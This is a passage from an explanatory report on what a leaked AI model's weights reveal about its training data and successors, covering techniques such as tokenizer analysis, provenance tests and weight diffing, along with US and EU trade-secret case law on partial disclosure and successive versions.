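For a rival, that may be more useful than the true list. The developer's data may include licensed archives or private conversations that the rival could not get even if it knew their names, whereas it can download the substitutes immediately. The true list would matter more to an author who wants to prove copying, or to a competitor who wants to understand how the developer chooses its data. A developer could therefore keep its list of training texts completely secret and still lose much of the advantage the list gave it. (Whether the law allows a rival to work this out from a leaked file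 is a separate question.)

SELECT needs both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Morris and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows some training details, such as the number of steps. They tested SELECT on models with at most 3 billion weights, and it has not been shown to find a substitute for a whole pretraining dataset.

### When the answer comes from the interpreter

An outsider could also give the weights to a strong language model and ask what the network trained on. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) recounts a 2026 report by MIT researchers that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this with small networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had only the middle layers of three language models with 7.2 million weights each. It correctly identified their training text as Python, English or Japanese in Roman letters in all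 six attempts.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an LLM's answers about a network's training data may be informed guesses. The warning is based on November 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a very common set of small pictures, as the training data for two networks, with 90% and 92% confidence. But it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on photographs of fast food, and it described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs.

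The study then rearranged the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, putting the vehicle outputs in unfamiliar positions. Claude still found the four outputs that belonged together, which shows it had read real structure in the weights. But it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order and was wrong about all nine pairs it interpreted. When the study scrambled the weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell to 45%.

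Claude did get some facts from the numbers alone. It correctly worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. The study used one interpreting model and ran most tests only once, so other models may do better. It did not test Astra, and its results do not explain away Astra's success with the three language models.

The same problem would arise with a leaked language model. An interpreter that lists web pages, Wikipedia and GitHub as the training data will usually be right, even if its answer does not depend on the weights. An easy check is to repeat the question with scrambled weights. If the answer stays the same, it is not evidence of what the developer used.

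### How much applies to a frontier pretraining mixture

The tokenizer method's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the model. For a frontier model with a new tokenizer, it could give good estimates of each language's share of the text used to train the tokenizer, and a rough estimate of the share that was code. A rival would still have to assume that the developer used similar proportions to train the model.

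LLMSurgeon is the only one of these methods that researchers have tested on complete pretraining mixtures of full-sized language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. It would probably give a useful estimate of the largest categories' shares of a leaked frontier base model's training data. It is much less likely to reveal how the developer filtered web pages or changed the mixture during training. Extraction also works on large commercial models, but it identifies particular texts rather than their share of the data.

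Membership inference could help show that a developer trained on a large collection of data, if the tester has a good reference model. For a closed frontier model, the closest reference models are likely to be inside the company.

WARP and SELECT do not currently apply to pretraining. Pretraining starts from random weights, which developers rarely release, and it changes them far more than a short round of fine-tuning does. Huang and colleagues also question whether blended checkpoints would still be useful for models trained in several stages with different goals. If the base model is available, these methods are more of a threat to post-training data than to pretraining data.

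A developer that builds on a public model is therefore more exposed than one that trains from scratch. Anyone who downloaded Miqu could also download Llama 2, which gave them both an approximate copy of the finished model and the exact weights Mistral had started from.

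## Using an older or related model to learn about its successor

What an old model reveals about a newer one depends on how much of the old one the developer reused. Outsiders often have to guess how much was reused, because the developer keeps the newer weights private and may say little about how it made them.

### How a successor can be related to the leaked model

The closest relationship is between an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same training run. They have the same architecture and tokenizer, the later weights were trained from the earlier ones, and all the data that shaped the leaked checkpoint also shaped its successor. An outsider with the earlier checkpoint misses only the training in between, but that training can greatly improve the model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo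 2 7B, an open model. At the end of its first training stage, after 929,000 steps, the model solved 24.4% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. The second stage used better web pages and more specialized data, and after 6,000 steps of it, less than 1% of all the steps so far, the model solved 64.5%.

A developer may instead keep the base model and redo the post-training. The base weights, architecture, tokenizer and pretraining data then carry over. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning changed OLMo 2's weights by 9.8% of their size, and that the rest of its post-training barely altered that figure. If a second post-training moved the same base equally far in an unrelated direction, the two assistants' weights would differ by about 14%. For comparison, 4-bit rounding changes the weights by about 9%, but its errors largely cancel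 out, while the changes from fine-tuning combine to alter the model's behavior. An old assistant can therefore have weights close to the new one's but behave quite differently.

Some developers train the new model from new random weights and reuse only the tokenizer, some of the data or what their engineers have learned. The new model's weights are then not derived from the old ones, but anything an outsider has correctly worked out about the reused data still applies to the new model.

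A successor with a new architecture usually has less in common with the older model. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24, and three quarters of those use a different kind of attention. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies LoRA corrections that adapt a phone's model to its user, and explains that corrections trained for the old model won't load on the new one.

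Even so, a model with a new architecture can inherit weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developer copied the token matrices and some of the attention weights from the previous generation, then ran a full pretraining. With the inherited weights, the model reached a set level of prediction error after 12.6 billion tokens instead of 21.5 billion. If the older model had been secret and had leaked, outsiders would have had the exact starting values of the copied weights, but not their values after pretraining.

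### Testing for shared ancestry

The test that traced Miqu to Llama 2 also works after a lot of further training. Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and found all 69 related pairs. One of these models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. A second version of the test works across architectures. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

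Training two models on the same data doesn't create this kind of relationship. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens of training, the test still classified them as unrelated.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test that shuffling a model's internal units doesn't affect. Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the signal passing through it. The test multiplies the matrices that produce the correction to get a single square matrix M, and then calculates

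R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

where d is the model's width, tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a signal unchanged. The subtraction removes a pattern that training produces in all such models, related or not. The test then measures how closely R matches between the two models and averages the result over the layers. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

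| Reference model | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Its chat version | 0.995 |
| Llama 2 7B | CodeLlama, which had much more further training | 0.336 |
| Llama 2 7B | Seven independently trained models | 0.0004 or less |
| Small GPT-2 models | Quantized copies | 0.999 (average) |
| Small GPT-2 models | Copies with 30–70% of the weights pruned | 0.937 (average) |
| Small GPT-2 models | Distilled students | 0.002 (average) |

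The test requires both models' weights, so an outsider with a leaked file can't use it on a successor that is available only as a service. The models must also have the same number of layers and the same width, and the test can't show which model came first.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can test whether a service runs on its model without seeing the service's weights. The test relies on a model's tendency to remember texts from late in training better than earlier ones. The developer measures how well the suspect model predicts the developer's own training texts and checks whether the results follow the order in which it trained on them. If the order was random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo,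 the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The method could help a developer show that a rival's product runs on a leaked model, but the rival could not use it to study the successor, because only the developer knows the order of the training data.

An outsider could still compare the leaked model's answers with its successor's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models are related by checking whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true descendant. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which was derived from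 Llama 2. A successor trained from scratch on the old data could therefore look like a descendant of the leaked model. Even a correct result would show only that the two models were related and would not reveal any of the successor's weights.

### What gpt-oss revealed about GPT-5

The most complete real example of using one model's weights to study another is a September 2025 investigation by Lennart Finke, which used gpt-oss to study GPT-5. OpenAI deliberately released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, under a license that lets anyone use and modify them, so the study did not involve a leak. The version of GPT-5 that Finke tested dates from two days later. This makes gpt-oss a relative of GPT-5 rather than its predecessor, and the study does not show that they share any weights.

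OpenAI's gpt-oss models share most of their tokenizer with the company's other recent models. Finke notes that OpenAI's models since GPT-4o have all used a tokenizer called o200k, which has about 200,000 tokens. The gpt-oss version adds tokens for structuring conversations. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so the list of tokens was already public. The gpt-oss release also revealed the embedding matrix, which contains a row of numbers for each token.

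Finke calculated the norm, or length, of each row by squaring its numbers, adding them up and taking the square root. The rows for about 936 tokens had norms of around 2, compared with more than 200 for the longest rows. These short rows included those for reserved tokens and isolated bytes that had probably never occurred in training. Weight decay would have kept shrinking these rows, and nothing in the training text would have lengthened them again.

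If the size of the training steps was constant, the length of an unused row after n steps would be roughly

length = r₀(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

where r₀ is its starting length, η the step size and λ the strength of the weight decay. Finke suggested that the short rows could therefore reveal how many steps OpenAI had used. But an outsider would need to know the other values, since doubling the decay and halving the number of steps would leave almost the same length.

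The English tokens with the longest rows were either very common or typical of reasoning and code, such as "code", "Moreover" and "Let's". Finke suggested that reinforcement learning on code may have come last, or that training may change reasoning words more. The non-English tokens with the longest rows included phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, as well as Abkhaz words.

Finke then tested whether GPT-5 had been trained on these odd phrases. A model receives each token as a number, without its spelling, so it can translate a token only if it learned in training what the number stands for. Finke asked GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and both gpt-oss models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name the language of each. Each model got four queries per token. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly.

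GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 tokens and wrong all four times for 19. All five models correctly translated a phrase meaning "watch explicit videos for free" at least twice. The correct answers are good evidence that GPT-5's training text contained some of the phrases. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that a phrase was absent, because the phrase may have occurred too rarely for the model to learn it.

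Finke suspected that OpenAI found the phrases on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they occur in spam and in lists of terms for moderators to block. Phrases with more GitHub search hits tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.448 (1 would be a perfect match). But as Finke acknowledged, phrases that are common on GitHub may also be common elsewhere on the internet, so the answers don't show where OpenAI found the phrases.

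A commenter objected that many things affect the length of an embedding row and that only further experiments could separate them. The commenter added that the weight-decay explanation assumes a particular kind of decay and separate matrices for input and output tokens. The matrices are separate, since OpenAI's parameter counts include two full token matrices. The other objections weaken Finke's conclusions about unused tokens and the order of training, but they have less effect on the GPT-5 result, because Finke used the lengths only to choose which tokens to test.

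The gpt-oss weights narrowed the search from 200,000 tokens to 50 promising ones. A leaked older model with the same tokenizer could have done the same. But the method works only for phrases that are single tokens, and a competitor would gain little from knowing that GPT-5 had seen some Chinese spam. Finke advised developers to remove uncommon strings from their tokenizers.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

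Researchers had already shown with much smaller models that comparing two versions can reveal text added between them. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, scored a phrase by how much more probable the update had made each of its tokens:

score = Σᵢ [P_new(tᵢ | earlier tokens) − P_old(tᵢ | earlier tokens)]

If an update raises the probabilities of the two tokens in a phrase from 0.01 and 0.20 to 0.05 and 0.90, the phrase's score is 0.04 + 0.70 = 0.74. A search program looks for the phrases with the highest scores, so the researcher doesn't need to know the text in advance.

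In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on Reddit comments, then trained another on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", a comparison of the two models ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second among possible phrases, although it occurred only six times in the messages. A search using only the new model did not find the phrase among its top 10,000 results. When the first three words were given as a prompt, the phrase came within the top 100.

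The researchers had trained the second model from a new random start, so the method worked with overlapping data and no shared weights. The method also produced false leads, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey", which scored well but never occurred in the messages. Someone using the method could be more confident about the topic of the added text than about its exact wording.

The method needs both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Someone with a leaked older model could get these from it, but the service running the new model might return only a few probabilities, or none. When the researchers restricted the new model's output in this way, the comparison revealed less. Further training also hid the added text. For a planted phrase of five tokens, the score fell from 3.27 to 0.26 after another stage of training on other data, and successive commercial models may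 be many stages apart. The largest dataset in the study had 103 million tokens, while some current models are trained on tens of trillions.

Later researchers have compared the internals of larger models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as teaching it false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and compared the numbers inside the networks at the first five tokens. For one of the baking models, the differences translated into words such as "Culinary".

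An AI agent given the internal differences between the two models, plus five chances to question both, identified the general topic for 91% of the fine-tuned models. Without the internal differences, it identified the topic for only 39%, even with 50 chances. But ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. The agents also failed in most cases when the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data. A broad post-training run at a large company would probably be just as hard to interpret.

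Public access to a model and its successor is enough to find differences in their style. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer one used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and formatted equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. These differences suggest a change in post-training but don't identify the data or method behind it. Huang and colleagues' WARP and Morris and colleagues' SELECT, two methods for studying fine-tuning data, need the weights of both models, so the successor's weights would have to leak too.

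### Moving old post-training to a new base

Someone with an old base model and the assistant made from it can extract the effect of the post-training and reuse it. Subtracting the base weights from the assistant's gives the change that post-training made, and adding this change to another base model may turn that model into an assistant as well:

new assistant ≈ new base + (old assistant − old base)

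Lin and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's open Llama models. They took the difference in weights between the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.0 and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1, with no further training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With Llama 3.0's post-training added | Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
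| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The combined model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own assistant but did much worse at competition mathematics. The old difference contained only Meta's earlier post-training, so it lacked Meta's later improvements.

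The two base models also have to be close. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several OLMo 2 checkpoints on mathematics and separately added each one's weight changes to the final base model, which scored 65.5 on GSM8K alone. The changes learned by a checkpoint from 6,000 steps earlier raised the score to 77.1, slightly above the 75.5 reached by fine-tuning the final model directly. The changes learned by a checkpoint from early in the first training stage lowered it to 19.6.

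Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) moved the effects of distillation between differently post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B. Applying the change from the reasoning version to the other versions worked as well as distilling them separately, which takes more computing. Chen and colleagues had less success when they copied users' LoRA corrections from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and the new model got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong.

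*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes realigning the weights of two releases so that fine-tuning can be transferred between them without retraining. If the releases have different numbers of layers, it suggests removing or repeating layers. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched layers by transferring behavior instead of weights. They recorded the old personalized model's predictions and trained a correction to make the new model match them. On film tagging, this came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's own choices, even when the architecture had changed.

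None of this reveals a closed successor's weights. Suppose the old base model has the weights (2.0, 1.0) and the old assistant has (2.1, 0.7), so post-training changed them by (0.1, −0.3). If the new base has (2.2, 0.9), adding that change gives (2.3, 0.6). But the developer's real new assistant might have (2.5, 0.4) after a different post-training, and an outsider couldn't learn this from the calculation. The outsider would also need the new base, which only the developer has in a partial leak.

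The method is more useful to a rival when the developer started from a public model. Anyone could subtract the weights of Llama 2 70B from those of Miqu to get roughly what Mistral had added, then try adding the difference to another model built on Llama 2. They would be reusing Mistral's old work and would learn nothing about the weights of Mistral Medium.

### What each relationship exposes

In every case, the leaked file was finished before the later training, so it can't contain the results of that training.

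| Relationship to the successor | Successor's weights | Successor's data | Successor's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint of the same run | A starting point, but not the final values | Traces of what the developer used before the leak | Architecture and tokenizer exposed; little of the recipe |
| Same base, new post-training | Exact base weights if the base leaked, an approximation if only the old assistant did | Traces of the pretraining data; nothing directly about the new post-training data | Architecture and tokenizer exposed; new post-training methods not exposed |
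| Fresh run with the same tokenizer or data | Not exposed | Findings about reused data still apply; a shared tokenizer can help outsiders test the new model | Only the parts of the design the developer kept |
| New architecture | Not exposed, except as starting values for any copied parts | Findings about reused data still apply | New design not exposed; reused training methods mostly unreadable in the old file |

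Horwitz and colleagues could recover an unreleased base model because every derivative they used already contained it, whereas a leaked predecessor does not contain its successor.

Outsiders may also be unsure which row of the table applies. The developer knows what it reused, and courts may treat successive versions differently depending on what was reused.

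## How courts treat partial disclosure and successive versions

American courts have often decided what stays secret after a company loses or gives away part of its technical information. The leading cases concern printing presses, helicopter engines and business software, so they apply to a leaked model only by analogy. Federal appeals courts, each covering a group of states called a circuit, decided them mostly under state law. Most states define a trade secret much as federal law does, because they have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute with similar wording.

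### Giving out one part and keeping another

Rockwell Graphic Systems made newspaper presses and replacement parts for them. It gave buyers assembly drawings, which show how the parts fit together. It kept a second set, showing each part's dimensions, alloys and methods of manufacture, for its engineers and the machine shops that made parts for it. During a lawsuit against a competitor, DEV Industries, Rockwell found 100 of these part drawings in DEV's possession. DEV's president had once worked for Rockwell. The trial court still ruled for DEV without a trial, reasoning that Rockwell had been careless with its drawings, partly because it did nothing to keep the assembly drawings secret.

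Posner (1991) rejected that reasoning for the Seventh Circuit in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*. He called it obvious that a company that makes some documents public, or part of one document, does not lose its secrets in the rest. The assembly drawings were therefore irrelevant, and a jury could still find that Rockwell had protected the part drawings well enough.

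Rockwell believed that a buyer could have a finished part and still not discover how to make it. Similarly, someone who obtains a leaked model can measure and use it, but most of the training recipe stays with the developer.

The case also involved old versions. Rockwell admitted giving customers a few part drawings, mainly of obsolete parts it no longer wanted to make. This did not affect its claim, because it had not accused DEV of taking any of those drawings. Posner did not have to consider whether a drawing of an obsolete part might reveal how Rockwell made its current ones. The harder question about an old checkpoint is similar: whether it might reveal how the developer makes its current models. DEV also pointed out that some of the disputed drawings were for presses Rockwell had stopped making, but Posner answered that owners would need parts for as long as those presses ran. By the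 same logic, a developer could still claim a retired model as a secret if customers would pay to use it.

DEV also argued that a company forfeits its real secrets by claiming ones it doesn't have. Posner found no such rule. If Mistral had marked everything about Miqu confidential, including the design it took from Llama 2, that alone would not have ended the secrecy of its own training data.

### A secret revision of a public document

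The closest precedent on successive versions is a dispute over instructions for overhauling part of a helicopter engine. Allison, the original manufacturer, issued the instructions and revised them repeatedly, and Rolls-Royce kept revising them after taking over Allison in 1995. Repair shops needed the instructions because they must certify that each overhaul followed a procedure approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

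AvidAir, an independent shop in Missouri, collected Revisions 1 to 7 from various sources in the 1990s. In 2003 the FAA found that AvidAir was not following the latest revision, Revision 13, which Rolls-Royce gave only to authorized repair centers. AvidAir then obtained a copy without permission, adjusted its work to the new measurements and certified that it complied.

The trial judge treated each revision as a separate piece of information and looked at the precautions in force when it came out.

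| Revision | Precautions at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | No clear contractual restriction, and no notice on the document | Not a trade secret |
| 11 | Unclear, because the precautions were changing | Undecided; Rolls-Royce later dropped the claim |
| 12 and 13 | Contracts that restricted distribution, and a notice on the document | Trade secret |

In *AvidAir Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corporation* (W.D. Mo. September 2009), Judge Smith ruled that Rolls-Royce could not turn the early revisions of the instructions back into secrets, partly because of a 1992 memo in which Allison had no objection to another company reprinting them. But the judge explained that a company may add new information to a public document and guard the revised version, because a mixture of public and secret information can be a trade secret.

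AvidAir argued on appeal that Revision 13 contained no engineering advance and too little new information to have any value. In *AvidAir Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corporation* (Melloy, 2011), the Eighth Circuit rejected this argument. Unlike patent law, trade-secret law does not require information to be new or non-obvious. Rolls-Royce had to show only that Revision 13 had value independent of the older public versions, even if the new specifications were "relatively minor" compared with the whole procedure.

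Much of Revision 13's value came from the FAA's rules. A shop with the document could certify that it had followed the current approved procedure, while a shop with only Revision 7 would have had to develop its own procedure and get it approved. AvidAir also saved the expense of working out the new specifications. It did not dispute that Rolls-Royce had developed them through research and testing.

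Protecting Revision 13 took nothing back from the public because, as Melloy noted, shops could still use everything in the earlier revisions, even where Revision 13 repeated it. But they could not justify taking Revision 13 itself by saying they already had most of its contents.

Rolls-Royce won $350,000 in damages for Revision 13 and the return of its documents, but the court refused to stop AvidAir from using a repair process that AvidAir had developed itself. In a later order in *AvidAir Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corporation*, Smith (2010) acknowledged that parts of the process resembled Rolls-Royce's documents closely enough to raise suspicion. But neither the judge nor the jury was convinced that AvidAir had probably copied them. AvidAir had an experienced engineer and plenty of public material, so it could have developed the process without Revision 13. The judge also refused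 to impose a five-year ban on AvidAir overhauling these engine parts.

### A successor that differs only slightly

In the worst case for a developer, its leaked model counts as public. The leaked model is then like one of the first ten revisions, and the successor, which the developer has guarded throughout, is like Revision 13. Melloy's reasoning suggests that the successor can still be a trade secret even if the developer made it by training the leaked model a little further.

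As OLMo 2's checkpoints showed, a little extra training can make a model much more valuable. The argument is weaker for a successor that performs about as well as the leaked model. Rolls-Royce could point to the FAA's rules even if its engineering changes were trivial, but no regulator requires anyone to use a developer's latest checkpoint. The developer would have to show that the successor itself has value, such as better answers or lower running costs.

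The improvement need not be large. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of the law, requires only an economic advantage that is "more than trivial". But Melloy cited a contrasting Second Circuit decision, *Nationwide v. Mortensen*, which denied protection to information that had changed in form but not in substance. Under that reasoning, a developer that only converted its leaked model to a new file format would probably not win protection for the converted version.

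Full-precision weights are a harder case. They contain information that a leaked 8-bit copy lacks, so the two differ in more than form. A court applying Melloy's test would ask whether that extra information has value independent of the leaked copy. Since a good 8-bit copy performs almost as well, the developer would need other evidence of value, such as evidence that the full-precision weights give better results when trained further.

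New material is also harder to identify in a model than in a document. An engineer can compare Revisions 12 and 13 and mark the new measurements, but further training may change billions of weights slightly, leaving no distinct passage to mark. The developer could still claim the change as a separate trade secret. Before issuing Revision 13, Rolls-Royce had sent out a short notice of one forthcoming change, and the trial judge found that this notice was a trade secret too. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a file containing only the difference between two versions, such as a LoRA correction.

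The analogy helps least in deciding what a rival may do. AvidAir took Revision 13, whereas in a partial leak the successor never leaves the developer. If the successor remains secret, the developer has a claim against someone who later steals it, but that secrecy does not stop a rival from running the leaked model or training it further if that model is public. Even if the rival's new model came to resemble the successor, the developer would have to show that the rival had used something still secret. Rolls-Royce failed on a similar point, although AvidAir had possessed the secret document.

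*Not the Cadillac of Trade Secrets, But Still Deserving of Protection*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Sunstein, warns that other circuits may be stricter than the Eighth about small changes.

### The program, the code behind it and the ideas inside it

A company can have several secrets in one product and lose one without losing the others. Trandes, which did engineering work for construction companies, had a program called the Tunnel System that made survey calculations for subway tunnels. Its president wrote the program as source code and then compiled it into object code. A contractor, Guy F. Atkinson, obtained the object code from Washington's transit authority without Trandes's approval, but never had the source code.

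Williams (1993), writing for the Fourth Circuit in *Trandes Corporation v. Guy F. Atkinson Company*, considered the source code and object code separately. The source code was a trade secret because Trandes had never shown it to anyone outside the company. The object code was a harder question, but it also qualified because Trandes had licensed only two complete copies, under promises of confidentiality and with passwords.

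The object code was valuable because Trandes made money by running the program on clients' data and returning the results. A single contract could bring in more than a million dollars. Anyone with the object code could offer much the same service without seeing the source code. A developer that answers customers' questions with a closed model earns money in the same way, so the argument applies easily to weights.

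Trandes was less successful with its claims to the program's engineering formulas and structure. Williams accepted that both could be trade secrets, but Trandes had not described either well enough for a jury to tell whether they were already common knowledge. Trandes's president declined at trial to say which formulas were unique to the company, on the ground that they were confidential.

| Layer of the software | Fourth Circuit's decision | Closest part of a model | Main difference |
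|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Trade secret | Training recipe | Source code is another form of the program; a recipe is a way of making a model |
| Object code | Trade secret | Weights | Weights are easier to build on, and a quantized copy is inexact |
| Formulas and structure | Claim failed because Trandes did not describe them | Architecture | A leaked model file reveals most of the architecture |

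The first difference helps the developer. Object code contains the same instructions as source code, so a patient programmer can work out some of the source code from it. Model weights don't contain the training settings and rejected experiments in this way, and outsiders have recovered very little of them. A court that accepts source code as a separate secret therefore has an even better reason to accept a training recipe as one.

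But keeping a training recipe secret protects less of the product than keeping source code secret does. A program is hard to change without its source code, but a rival can fine-tune leaked weights without the recipe, as users did with Miqu. The rival needs the recipe only to train a new model. Even with the recipe, a rival couldn't easily reproduce the weights. Compiling source code can take minutes, whereas repeating a large training run may take months, and new random starting weights would produce a different model.

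The comparison is weakest for the architecture. Trandes could have won by describing the program's structure to the court, but a developer whose model file has leaked could describe the architecture perfectly and still lose, because people who downloaded the file can read the architecture from it.

Williams added in a footnote that makers of ordinary software, who distribute object code freely but keep the source code to themselves, can still claim the source code as a secret, though not the object code. The case did not depend on this point because Trandes's situation was different. Still, the footnote suggests that a developer's training recipe could stay secret even if a court treated a leaked model as entirely public.

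### Secrets in the way parts fit together

Many developers build models from published components, such as a familiar architecture, public web pages and a reinforcement learning algorithm that another company has described in detail. A developer may still have a combination secret if competitors don't know how it puts those components together.

The Second Circuit accepted such a claim in a dispute over banking software. Integrated Cash Management (ICM) sold a product made of four general-purpose programs: a database manager, a communications program, a menu system and a report writer. Two of its programmers left for a competitor, Digital Transactions, which had a prototype database manager within two weeks. They argued that nothing about the individual programs was secret. The court held that the secret lay in how the programs worked together (Altimari, 1990, *Integrated Cash Management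 Services, Inc. v. Digital Transactions, Inc.*). ICM had spent years working this out, and its advertising described the product's benefits but not its design.

The programmers had also used what they learned at ICM about which arrangements of the programs did not work. This knowledge resembles what a developer learns from failed training runs. The American Law Institute rejects any requirement that a company use its secrets, because it would endanger protection for "negative" information about what to avoid. A developer that has kept its failures secret may therefore claim what it learned from them as a trade secret, even though no version of its model contains that information.

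A trade secret claim to a combination can also survive when every claim to its separate elements fails. Decision Insights had software that predicted the outcome of negotiations, partly with published formulas. It accused a competitor, Sentia, of using its source code after a former consultant wrote a rival program in about six weeks. Decision Insights failed to show that any of twelve portions of its program was a trade secret. In *Decision Insights, Incorporated v. Sentia Group, Incorporated* (2011), the Fourth Circuit nevertheless sent the claim to the whole program back to the trial court. Someone who helped write the program had identified 13 processes in the code and charted their order, and testified that outsiders did not know the sequence. The Fourth Circuit did not decide that the program was a trade secret, and its opinion is not binding precedent.

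In 2018, the same court went further and accepted that even entirely public information can qualify as a trade secret if someone combines it in a way that adds value, according to Winston & Strawn's *Fourth Circuit Holds That Trade Secret Protection Can Exist for Combinations* (2018).

These cases suggest that a developer could argue after a leak that its complete training recipe is still a trade secret, even if outsiders learned the architecture from the file and estimated the data mixture from the tokenizer and the model's output. The developer could concede that the architecture and data mixture are no longer secret and still claim the whole recipe, which includes the order of the data, the changes in settings during training and the tests it used to decide when to move to the next stage. A rival that knew only those two elements would not know how to reproduce the whole.

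The objection is that a developer can't make exposed elements secret again simply by listing them together. The American Law Institute excludes self-evident variations on known methods from trade secret protection, although it also says that courts should judge the secrecy of the whole. In 2002, the Eighth Circuit, which later decided AvidAir's appeal, refused to protect a combination in *Strategic Directions v. Bristol-Myers Squibb*. Go Syfert's *Julie Rsch. Labs., Inc. v. Select Photographic Eng'g*, a page of case citations, quotes the court's reason, which was that the design choices were obvious, widely known, easy to discover legitimately or already in sales literature.

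The objection is strong against a claim to the architecture, because a leaked model file exposes both the parts (the layers, attention matrices and experts) and how they are combined. It is much weaker against a claim to the training sequence. A competitor who knows that a developer used web pages, code and reinforcement learning still doesn't know when to introduce each kind of data or how much of it to use. Even though GRPO had been published, the DAPO team had to find several missing details by experiment.

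The same combination may become less secret over time. If other laboratories publish similar sequences, an arrangement that once took months of experiments to find may become an obvious choice, even if nobody learns what the developer did. A combination claim is therefore safest when the developer can identify a specific relationship between the elements that competitors still don't know.

### The European wording

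European law's definition of secrecy explicitly covers combinations of information. Under *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information is secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it or have ready access to it "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". American courts reach a similar result through case law and the word "compilation" in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act.

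A European developer could therefore rely on the text itself when outsiders know parts of its recipe. The wording does not make those parts secret again. If a leak has revealed the architecture, competitors may know it while the complete recipe remains secret "as a body".

The word "precise" might help a developer that has lost only a quantized copy. Competitors would have approximate weights but not their precise values, so the original could still meet the directive's test of secrecy. It would also have to meet the other two tests, which IPPT's *Article 2* page lists as commercial value that results from secrecy and reasonable steps to keep the information secret. As in the United States, that commercial value would be hard to prove if the copy works nearly as well as the original.

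"The person lawfully in control of the information" must take the reasonable steps. In a case like Miqu, where a customer's employee leaked a copy that the customer lawfully had, a court might therefore have to consider the customer's precautions as well as Mistral's.

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the European definition follows the wording of TRIPS, an international trade agreement. It adds that EU countries may, within limits, protect trade secrets more strongly than the directive requires, so the result could vary by country.

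### What the owner gave away and what someone stole

A developer that deliberately publishes a model gives up the secrecy of that file. Posner reasoned that if Rockwell had given customers the disputed drawings without asking for confidentiality, DEV could have properly obtained them from those customers. Rockwell would then have had no remedy even if DEV had stolen its copies, because it had already given up the secret. The same reasoning would prevent OpenAI from claiming the gpt-oss weights as a secret, but not from claiming the methods it kept secret.

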